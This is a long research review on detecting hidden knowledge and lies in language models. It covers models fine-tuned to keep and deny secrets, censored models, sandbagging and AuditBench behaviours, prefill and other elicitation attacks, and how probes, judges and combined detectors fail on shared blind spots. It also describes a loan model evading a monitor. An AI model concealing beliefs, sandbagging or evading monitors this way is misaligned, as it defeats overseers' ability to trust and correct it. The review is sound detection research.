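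They then tried to extract the secrets. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess each secret using each method's output. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods were prefill attacks, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In one variant, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. They worked less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

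Methods that read the model's internals also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. One was the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they would predict if the model stopped there. Another was the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into components that people can often interpret. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same information from the base models. This information helped the auditor only in the encoded-instruction setting, where the base model could already decode some Base64.

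The internal methods did worse on direct questions about the secret than on ordinary conversation. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so only some refusals carry a trace of it. This complicates the labels, because a model may know a secret, in the sense that it uses the secret elsewhere, without using it when it denies knowing it.

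Training can also leave clues that a real secret would not. In an earlier draft of the study, the secret-word and gender models were fine-tuned without any unrelated conversations, and their activations leaned towards the secret whatever the subject. This made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so anyone who had calibrated a probe on those models would have trusted it too much. Cywiński and colleagues dealt with this by adding at least ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

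Cooney and colleagues think the word and instruction models may have learned only which outputs go with which inputs, without representing any secret. They regard the gender model as the best-verified of the published open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. But when they gave it unfamiliar questions, the version trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. Another group's model, trained to assume a male user, assumed one in only 49% of cases.

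### Models that developers trained to censor

Some models on the market already hide knowledge, so researchers don't have to implant it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) examines models from Chinese developers that refuse, deflect or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. For example, Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they must hold at least some of the relevant facts.

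Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the final tests. To get the true answers, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, answer each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that another developer's model confirmed, which left more than 1,500. A judge then recorded whether each answer from a censored model mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact.

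Three methods drew out the most facts. The first dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official line and an "Unbiased AI" then replies. The second placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question. The third fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty about other subjects. On the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, this fine-tuning raised the share of facts that appeared over ten answers from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored topics, so the extra facts must have come from the model itself rather than from the fine-tuning.

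The two methods that need no fine-tuning also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed every falsehood. Having the model write the user's turn worked very well on two of the secret-keeping models but failed on the censored ones, whose continuations were usually very short or still censored. A method's success with one kind of hidden knowledge is therefore a poor predictor of its success with another.

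Part of the improvement came from disrupting the concealment, regardless of what the examples contained. Answers became more honest even when the 16 examples were replies to random chat messages. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation also helped.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested lie detectors on the censored answers. The simplest was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether the answer was accurate. This self-classification did nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model to confess to inaccuracies in its last answer was less reliable, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Linear probes did about as well as self-classification on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and worse on Qwen3-32B.

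They concluded that lie detection "may be a surprisingly easy problem", but their labels don't support a claim that broad. They labelled an answer untruthful if it scored badly for accuracy and mentioned no more than half of the reference facts, even if it contradicted none of them. The label therefore depends on the facts, not on what the model believed. GPT-4.1-mini has no access to Qwen's beliefs and still did best, which suggests that doing well on the test depends mostly on knowing the subject. The censored models give good evidence that a model holds hidden facts in general, but they can't show whether it knew the truth behind a particular false answer. The 27% of facts that never came up may be well hidden or unknown to the model.

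### The objection of Smith, Chughtai and Nanda

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. They define this as systematic attempts to make someone else believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. They argue largely from cases where the obvious label turns out to be doubtful.

In one case, a model learned to assess loan applications from training data that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The summaries would look the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, an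 experimenter would have to change what the model believes about its observer and see whether its behaviour changes.

Another example comes from MASK, a published honesty test. In the prompt, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether a facility has had a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. Under MASK, the answer would count as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

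In a third case, the user says that a correct answer to a virology question will help them make a biological weapon, and asks for a single-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to say this. Cooney and colleagues later found a more basic fault in a published dataset built on the same idea. A model trained not to refuse requests disagreed with the answer key in 34% of cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model can be wrong too, but where the key is wrong, a sincere answer may be labelled a lie.

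Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. They think all of them are useful and none is enough alone.

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, without asking about its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But the experimenter still has to establish the belief, so reflexes, role-play and beliefs that shift with the prompt cause the same trouble as before.
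- They could take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is clear. If it deceives without writing this down, the label will say "honest", and a detector that merely responds to talk of deception will look as good as one that detects deception itself.
- They could implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on many invented documents that treat it as true. This works for some beliefs and fails for others, especially implausible ones, so the experimenter must still check what the model believes. Training the model to hide the belief then removes some of the behaviour that would confirm it.
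- They could study models in realistic work, where a model's actions may contradict its words. These settings offer better evidence of belief but also more rival explanations, and present models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
- They could hope that detectors developed on simple cases will also work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this may turn out to be true. But nobody can test it without examples of the serious cases, and a developer would want such a test before pausing a product because of a detector's output.

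The objection is weaker against detectors of hidden knowledge than against detectors of strategic deception, because an experimenter can show that a model is hiding a fact without knowing why. But the experimenter does need to know that the model knows the fact at the time, and most of the doubtful cases are doubtful because this is uncertain.

### Models whose beliefs were checked

Cooney and colleagues took up the second of these workarounds and added a further check. They built model organisms from two related models that reason in writing, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. There were seven hidden behaviours. Two were gender secrets, one for each gender, and another was the maths sandbagger. The other four came from an earlier collection called AuditBench:

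- avoiding help with requests that could increase animal suffering
- praising the work of users who seem to be Anthropic researchers
- inventing citations in answers about AI safety
- subtly promoting itself over other models

One of the 14 combinations would not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 models.

To make each model, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the base model to reason about it openly but deny it in the answer. They collected the base model's replies to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and another model made small edits for consistency. They discarded replies in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then fine-tuned the base model on the rest with the system prompt removed, so that the behaviour no longer depended on the prompt.

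The reasoning was part of the training material, so a line such as "I know the user is female" could be just a learned habit. To test for this, Cooney and colleagues wrote new tasks in which the belief is relevant but the question does not ask about it, like the French translation described at the start. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. A perfect score was unlikely because many questions have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender. The sandbaggers, whose reasoning mentioned underperforming 94% of the time, were given problems such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle that hides a calculation in a story.

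This is better evidence of belief than there was for earlier model organisms, but it is uneven. Cooney and colleagues report the additional tests for only six of the 13 models. For the other seven, the AuditBench models, the only evidence is the chain of thought. The sandbaggers' 94% also comes from the chain of thought, so it shows that the reasoning carries over to new problems but does not independently confirm the belief.

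The test questions covered each model's hidden behaviour, which it should falsely deny, and behaviours it did not have, which it should truthfully deny. For instance, a gender model also had to say whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. Cooney and colleagues trained the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier separately for each model.

They had reason to expect good results, because on prompted lies the detectors do better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and a published index of capability was between 0.41 and 0.71. On the trained secrets, however, all three detectors that do not read the reasoning fell sharply. These are the medians:

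| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up-question probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fall is not in doubt, but its exact size is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues say in one place that the figures for prompted lies come from the same models and in another that they come from their base models, but the separate results for the two base models give different medians.

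The judge that reads the chain of thought had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained secrets. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the way they made the models helped the judge reach this figure. They trained the models to write their secrets down and selected for replies that did so, and the judge reads the same text. Their check would have excluded any model that kept its secret out of its reasoning, and the judge would do worst on such models. Even with this advantage, the judge did worse than on prompted lies, where it scored 0.97 and 0.95 on the two base models.

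#### Why the detectors failed in different ways

A detector's low score on a trained secret could come from the training or from the type of secret. Cooney and colleagues' results on prompted gender secrets, given earlier, help to separate the two. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were at chance even without fine-tuning, and their AUROCs were no higher than 0.70, so a better threshold would not have made them reliable. These two detectors do poorly on this type of secret whether or not it has been trained in. The follow-up-question probe did well on the prompted version, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, so fine-tuning seems to be responsible for its low score on the trained version.

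It is unclear why fine-tuning has this effect. A general shift in the activations is not an obvious explanation, since the probe was retrained on each fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have turned the denial into a habit that the model follows without drawing on what it knows, much as Cywiński and colleagues suggest for their own models' refusals. In that case, some of the denials the probe missed are not lies and were mislabeled. Or the model may still be lying, but in a way that looks different internally from the lies about cities on which the probe was trained. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also covered only the gender secrets, so it does not show that fine-tuning caused the probe's misses on the other models.

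### Establishing a belief is already lie detection

To label a denial as a lie, an experimenter has to show that the model believes the opposite, and any procedure that can show this is already a kind of lie detector. Smith et al. and Cooney et al. both point out this circularity. As a result, a test set can contain only lies that some method can detect in some setting. If a lie leaves no sign in the model's reasoning, activations or behaviour elsewhere, experimenters can't label it with confidence, so they can't measure how often detectors miss such lies.

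Cooney and colleagues divide the evidence for a belief into three kinds: what the model does, what its internals show, and how it acquired the belief. Detectors already use the first two, so only the third is separate evidence. It is strongest for well-known facts that a model almost certainly learned in its original training, which is one reason so many experiments use trivia. It is weaker for secrets implanted by experimenters, because fine-tuning may change what a model says without changing what it believes.

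Experimenters can reduce the circularity by establishing the belief in one setting and testing the detector in another. For example, the gender models reveal their belief in a translation, and experimenters then test the detector on a denial. This works if the belief persists across settings, which Smith and colleagues warn against assuming. The selection may also help detectors that weren't used to make it. Cooney and colleagues ask whether making a lie detectable by several methods tends to make it easier for other methods to detect. This seems likely for a model that writes out its secret just before denying it, because the secret is then in the text the model processes as it answers, where a probe might pick it up.

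Errors in the labels can make a detector look worse than it is. Let *e* be the share of supposed lies that involve no contrary belief, and suppose that the detector treats these as it treats honest answers. Then

measured true positive rate = (1 − *e*) × true positive rate + *e* × false positive rate

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of real lies and flags 2% of honest answers. If a third of the supposed lies are reflexes, it will appear to catch only 61% of lies, and its balanced accuracy will appear to be 0.79 instead of 0.94.

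Selection can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all lies leave a trace in the chain of thought, and a judge catches 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The judge therefore catches half of all lies, but if the test set contains only lies with a trace, it will appear to catch 90%. Both errors can occur in one test set, and the experimenter sees only their combined effect.

Constructed ground truth is therefore a way to calibrate detectors, and it has errors of its own. It should not count as a fourth vote alongside behavioural tests, probes and readings of the chain of thought, because an auditor examining a new model has no labels for its answers. The model organisms provide only estimates of how far to trust each detector. If all of these estimates come from the same model organisms, a mistake in the labels can distort them all at once, and the detectors may then agree without anyone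 noticing the mistake.

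## How much is agreement between several weak detectors worth?

Suppose an auditor runs three detectors on a model: a behavioural test, an activation probe and a judge that reads the chain of thought. Each one flags 70% of models that conceal something and 10% of honest ones. These invented rates are generous, since each detector would be about as accurate as the best one Cooney and colleagues tested on trained secrets. Before any test, the auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is concealing something. The value of agreement is how much that probability should change when all three detectors flag the model, or when none does.

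### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, a detector's result multiplies the odds:

odds of concealment after the result = odds before × *L*

Here *L* is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model conceals than if it does not. If *t* is the detector's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate, then

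*L* for an alarm = *t* / *f* = 0.7 / 0.1 = 7

*L* for a silence = (1 − *t*) / (1 − *f*) = 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3

One alarm raises the odds from 1/19 to 7/19, a probability of 7/(7 + 19), or 27%. If one detector gives no alarm, the odds fall from 1/19 to 1/57, a probability of 1.7%.

The auditor can multiply the detectors' ratios together if the detectors are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that among concealing models, and separately among honest ones, one detector's result doesn't help predict another's. Three alarms then multiply the odds by 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 and raise the probability of concealment to about 95%. Three silences multiply the odds by 1/27 and lower it to about 0.2%.

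Conditionally independent detectors still tend to agree. In the example, each detector flags 13% of all models but 26% of those that another detector has flagged, because those models are more likely to be concealing something. Conditional independence only rules out other reasons for agreement, such as two detectors both reacting to fiction.

At the other extreme, the three detectors could be copies of one another. The second and third would then add no information, so the probability would stay at 27% after three alarms and 1.7% after three silences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) draws the same contrast for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

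The error rates of the individual detectors don't show where between these extremes a real set lies. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, use inequalities that limit how often several tests can agree, whatever the dependence between them. Under these limits, the share of models flagged by all three detectors in the example could be anywhere from 10% to 70% for concealing models and from 0% to 10% for honest ones. If both figures were 10%, three alarms would be equally common in the two groups and the probability of concealment would stay at 5%. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out that medicine has the same difficulty when researchers have studied each test only in isolation. The simplest response is to assume conditional independence, which the review calls a strong assumption.

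### A shared blind spot

Independence can fail because some concealing models escape every detector. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes such cases using a reliability engineering model of backup components that fail for a common reason. The paper applies it to AI auditors that share parts with the systems they audit, but the arithmetic is the same for detectors.

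Let *g* be the share of concealing cases that all the detectors miss. In the remaining cases, each detector misses independently with probability *q*. For *n* detectors,

miss rate of one detector = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*

rate at which all *n* miss = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*ⁿ

Suppose the blind spot covers 10% of concealing cases and each detector still misses 30% overall. Then *q* is 0.22, and all three detectors miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, or about 11% of concealing cases. If their misses were independent, all three would miss 0.3³, or 2.7%. Adding detectors with the same blind spot shrinks only the second term, so the joint miss rate never falls below 10%.

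You couldn't see this in the individual results, because each detector still catches 70% of concealing models. The effect appears in how many more models each later detector catches. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first missed. In the example, the second detector catches 52% of the concealing models that the first missed, and the third catches only 24% of those that the first two missed.

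The blind spot hardly affects the value of three alarms, which still raise the probability of concealment to about 96% if the detectors' false alarms are independent. Shared false alarms reduce that value far more. Suppose that 2% of honest models set off all three detectors, perhaps because they write a lot of fiction, while each detector's overall false positive rate stays at 10%. All three then flag 2.1% of honest models instead of 0.1%, and three alarms raise the probability of concealment to only 47%. Independent detectors rarely all raise a false alarm on the same model, so even a small shared cause accounts for most of the joint false alarms.

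An auditor therefore has to consider dependence between detectors separately for concealing models and for honest models. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, similarly corrects its formulas with one covariance term for infected animals and another for healthy ones.

### Cases of varying difficulty

Detectors can also fail together simply because some cases are harder than others, even if no case defeats all of them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for computer programs in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. The calculations that made this look attractive assumed that the versions would fail independently.

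In terms of detectors, let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a detector misses concealing case *x*. For any one case, two detectors miss independently, so they both miss with probability *θ*(*x*)². The average over all cases is

P(both miss) = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The second equality is the definition of variance. Popov and Littlewood (2004) give this derivation in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* and conclude that independence holds only if every case is equally difficult, which they think is probably never true.

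Suppose each detector has a 0.1 probability of missing each case in one half of the concealing cases and a 0.5 probability in the other half. The mean miss probability is still 0.3 and its variance is 0.04, so two detectors both miss 0.09 + 0.04, or 13%, of cases. Three detectors all miss (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2, or 6.3%, compared with 2.7% under independence.

This happens even if the detectors are built entirely separately, because the same cases will still be hard for all of them. The effect on a system's reliability can be large. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical population of programs that each fail on about two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would need five programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but 17 with the variation in difficulty that they assumed. More recently, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48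 programs written by AI agents and found that they did not fail independently.

Unlike a blind spot, variation in difficulty does not set a minimum joint miss rate. In the example, the joint miss rate falls to about 0.05% with ten detectors, which is far above the 0.0006% that independence would give but low enough to be useful.

A later version of the model, by Littlewood and Miller, allows each detector its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

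P(both miss) = (mean of *θ*₁) × (mean of *θ*₂) + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

The covariance can be negative. If one detector misses the first half of the cases with probability 0.1 and the second half with probability 0.5, while another does the reverse, only 5% of cases are missed by both. If their misses were independent, it would be 9%. This is the best argument for combining different kinds of detector, since cases that are hard for a probe may be easy for a judge. But Popov and Littlewood consider a negative covariance unlikely for software, and using different methods does not guarantee one.

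The table shows how strongly three negative detector results count against concealment under each assumption. False alarms are independent except in the last row, where the detectors are copies of one another. The last two columns use different starting probabilities of concealment.

| Relation between misses | Concealing models that all three miss | Probability after three silences, starting at 5% | Probability after three silences, starting at 50% |
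|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Varying difficulty | 6.3% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Shared blind spot | 11.0% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| Copies | 30.0% | 1.7% | 25.0% |

The strong hope requires about 95% confidence that a model is not concealing anything. An auditor who initially puts the probability of concealment at 5% has that confidence before running any test, so little of it comes from the detectors. An auditor who starts at 50% reaches 95% confidence only if the detectors' misses are independent.

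More detectors do not help this auditor if they share the blind spot. If ten detectors all stayed silent, the probability of concealment would be 22%, up from 13% after three. It rises because an honest model has only a 35% chance of passing all ten when each independently raises false alarms 10% of the time, while a model in the blind spot always passes.

### Telling a blind spot from varying difficulty

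With labelled cases, an auditor can test whether detectors are dependent instead of assuming they are independent. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes this point about medical tests for patients whose true condition is known. For detectors, the auditor would take only the concealing cases and divide the rate at which two detectors both miss by the product of their separate miss rates. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates that the two tend to fail together. The ratio is 1.4 in the varying-difficulty example and 1.6 in the blind-spot example. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar ratio for an AI system that writes code and another that checks it.

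However, data on pairs cannot show which of the two problems is present. The blind-spot example has a joint miss rate of 14.4% for any two detectors. The same figure would arise without a blind spot if half the cases had a miss rate of 6.7% and the other half 53.3%, and each detector would still miss 30% overall. The two situations come apart only with more detectors:

| Number of detectors | All miss, with a blind spot | All miss, with varying difficulty |
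|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.1% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a similar demonstration, crediting the point to Toeda. They draw on earlier research in which nine language model judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. Assuming that each judge misses 10% of faults, they calculate that a blind spot could account for at most 4.6% of all faults. With a blind spot of that size, all nine judges would miss the same 4.6% or so of faults, compared with only 0.9% if faults merely varied in difficulty. An auditor therefore needs to record how often three or more detectors miss the same case, and should not rely on a table of pairwise correlations.

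For the same reason, the "effective number" of detectors can mislead. If *r* is the correlation between the misses of any two detectors, the usual formula is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

In the blind-spot example, *r* is 0.26, so ten detectors have an effective number of 3. But all ten miss the same 10% of concealing cases, whereas three independent detectors would all miss the same case only 2.7% of the time. The formula for the effective number comes from survey sampling, where it describes how precisely a sample estimates an average. It does not measure how often every detector fails on the same case, which is what an auditor worried about hidden knowledge cares about.

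### Rules for combining detectors

So far the detectors have all agreed. In practice they will often disagree, and the auditor needs a rule for turning mixed results into a decision. The simplest rules flag a model if any detector raises an alarm, if a majority do, or if all do. Böttcher and colleagues give formulas for each under conditional independence. For three detectors with the same true positive rate *t*, the combined true positive rates are

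any alarm: 1 − (1 − *t*)³

majority: 3*t*² − 2*t*³

all alarms: *t*³

Replacing *t* with *f* gives the combined false positive rates. The table applies the rules to the running example and adds the miss rates for the blind spot and for cases with miss rates of 0.1 and 0.5. False alarms are independent throughout.

| Rule | Honest models flagged | Concealing models missed, if independent | Missed, with a blind spot | Missed, with varying difficulty |
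|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Any alarm | 27.1% | 2.7% | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| All alarms | 0.1% | 65.7% | 57.7% | 57.3% |

If 500 of 10,000 models conceal something and the detectors are independent, the any-alarm rule catches about 487 of the 500 but also flags about 2,570 honest models. The all-alarms rule flags only about 10 honest models but catches only 172 concealing ones. The majority rule catches 392 concealing models and flags 266 honest ones.

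The any-alarm rule suits an auditor who wants to clear a model, because few concealing models get past it. But its performance worsens the most if the detectors tend to miss the same models. In the blind-spot example, its miss rate rises from 2.7% to 11%. The all-alarms rule suits an auditor who wants to be sure before accusing a model, and it likewise depends on the detectors' false alarms being independent.

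The majority rule beats a single detector on both kinds of error in every column of the table, but this is not guaranteed. Eckhardt and Lee showed that majority voting increases errors on any input where more than half of the programs fail, and that adding programs increases them further. Suppose that detectors always catch one half of the concealing cases and independently miss each case in the other half with probability 0.6. A single detector misses 30% overall, but a majority of three misses 32%, and the rate approaches 50% as detectors are added. An auditor who suspects that such hard cases exist has reason to prefer the any-alarm rule, despite its false alarms.

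#### Weighting the detectors

All three of these rules treat every alarm alike. A weighted sum gives more weight to more informative results. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + log *L*₁ + log *L*₂ + log *L*₃

With natural logarithms, each detector in the example adds 1.95 to the total if it raises an alarm and subtracts 1.10 if it does not. The auditor flags the model if the total passes a threshold. If the results are conditionally independent and the likelihood ratios are correct, no other rule catches more concealing models at the same false positive rate.

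For three identical detectors, the sum depends only on the number of alarms, so changing the threshold just reproduces the three rules above. The sum still helps an auditor choose between them. Two alarms out of three raise the probability of concealment from 5% to 46%, so an auditor who wants to act only when concealment is more likely than not needs all three alarms.

The weights make more difference when the detectors are unequal. Suppose the third detector catches only 40% of concealing models but flags just 2% of honest ones, as in the table of invented results near the start. An alarm from it then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and the absence of one has a ratio of 0.61. A majority vote treats any two alarms the same, but the probability of concealment is 71% if the third detector and only one other raise alarms, and 61% if the other two do and the third does not.

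There are 256 possible rules for combining the yes/no results of three detectors into a decision, and 65,536 for four. Böttcher and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches these rules for the best trade-offs between misses and false alarms. They tried it on three rapid COVID-19 tests, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens, that each caught between 68% and 75% of infections. One of the best rules counts a patient as infected if the Siemens test is positive or if both of the others are. They calculate that this rule catches about 85% of infections with almost no false alarms, because the studies behind the Siemens test had a median false positive rate of zero. The calculation assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, which Böttcher and colleagues warn may not be true.

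A weighted sum also assumes that the detectors are independent, so it counts the same evidence several times when they aren't. For three silences in the blind-spot example, the separate ratios multiply to 0.037. The correct ratio is the joint miss rate divided by the rate at which all three are silent on honest models, which is 0.11/0.729, or 0.15. The auditor would treat the silences as about four times stronger evidence of honesty than they are. To avoid this, the auditor can estimate a likelihood ratio for each pattern of results, but three detectors have eight patterns and ten have 1,024, and some of the patterns that matter most are rare.

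### How many labelled cases are needed

Suppose that an auditor tests a set of detectors on *n* independent concealing models and that at least one detector catches each of them. If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no joint misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with trained secrets, and for that many models the bound is 21%. Finding no joint misses in 13 models would therefore be compatible with independent misses, varying difficulty or the 10% blind spot. The chance of that result would be 22% with the blind spot and 70% with independent misses, so it would favour independence over the blind spot only by a factor of about three.

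To lower the bound to 5%, the auditor would need 59 models without a joint miss. A bound of 1% would take about 300 models with no joint misses, or about 470 with one.

Asking each model more questions is a poor substitute for testing more models. If a model's way of concealing its secret defeats all the detectors on one question, it will probably defeat them on others. The formula for the effective number works well here because the aim is to estimate an average. If the correlation between joint misses on questions put to the same model is 0.5, then 100 questions to each of 13 models are worth about 26 independent cases, and further questions add almost nothing. Even the 13 models may count as fewer if they are closely related, as Cooney and colleagues' models are.

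The auditor also needs honest cases to measure how often the detectors raise false alarms together. To trust the 95% figure after three alarms, the auditor would have to know that the joint false alarm rate is about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 independent honest cases without a joint false alarm. Honest cases are easier to collect than concealing ones, but they would have to include fiction, role-play and anything else that might set off several detectors at once.

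These sample sizes also assume that the labelled cases are representative. A test set can contain only secrets that experimenters could confirm, so the measured joint miss rate will probably be too low no matter how many models the set contains.

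## Why do different detectors fail on the same cases?

Building two detectors separately does not make their errors independent. The classic evidence comes from software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program reads up to 100 simulated radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

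Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities also made the same mistakes. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

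Some of the faults show how this happened. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification, and programmers who had never spoken to each other had the same gaps.

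The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs and did not make voting useless. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification and again a million tests. At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same input in 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once.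 In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting did little about shared faults, because when two of the three programs have the same fault, their wrong answer wins the vote.

### Language models make similar mistakes

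Many detectors of hidden knowledge use a language model as a judge, so it matters whether different language models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor guide. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

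The measure is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they overlap completely. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, it would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure to treat two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of the models' output probabilities. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and Goel and colleagues could not establish its cause.

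They also had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Two judges with this bias and the same misconception would probably both overlook a deliberate falsehood that matched it.

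Using a judge from another developer only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a direct relationship between them. Ghanem points out that a judge from another developer may have different safety training and partly different ancestry, but it has usually learned from most of the same public text.

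The size of the overlap is less certain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But an event nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident wrong answers on only 12 questions, and the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

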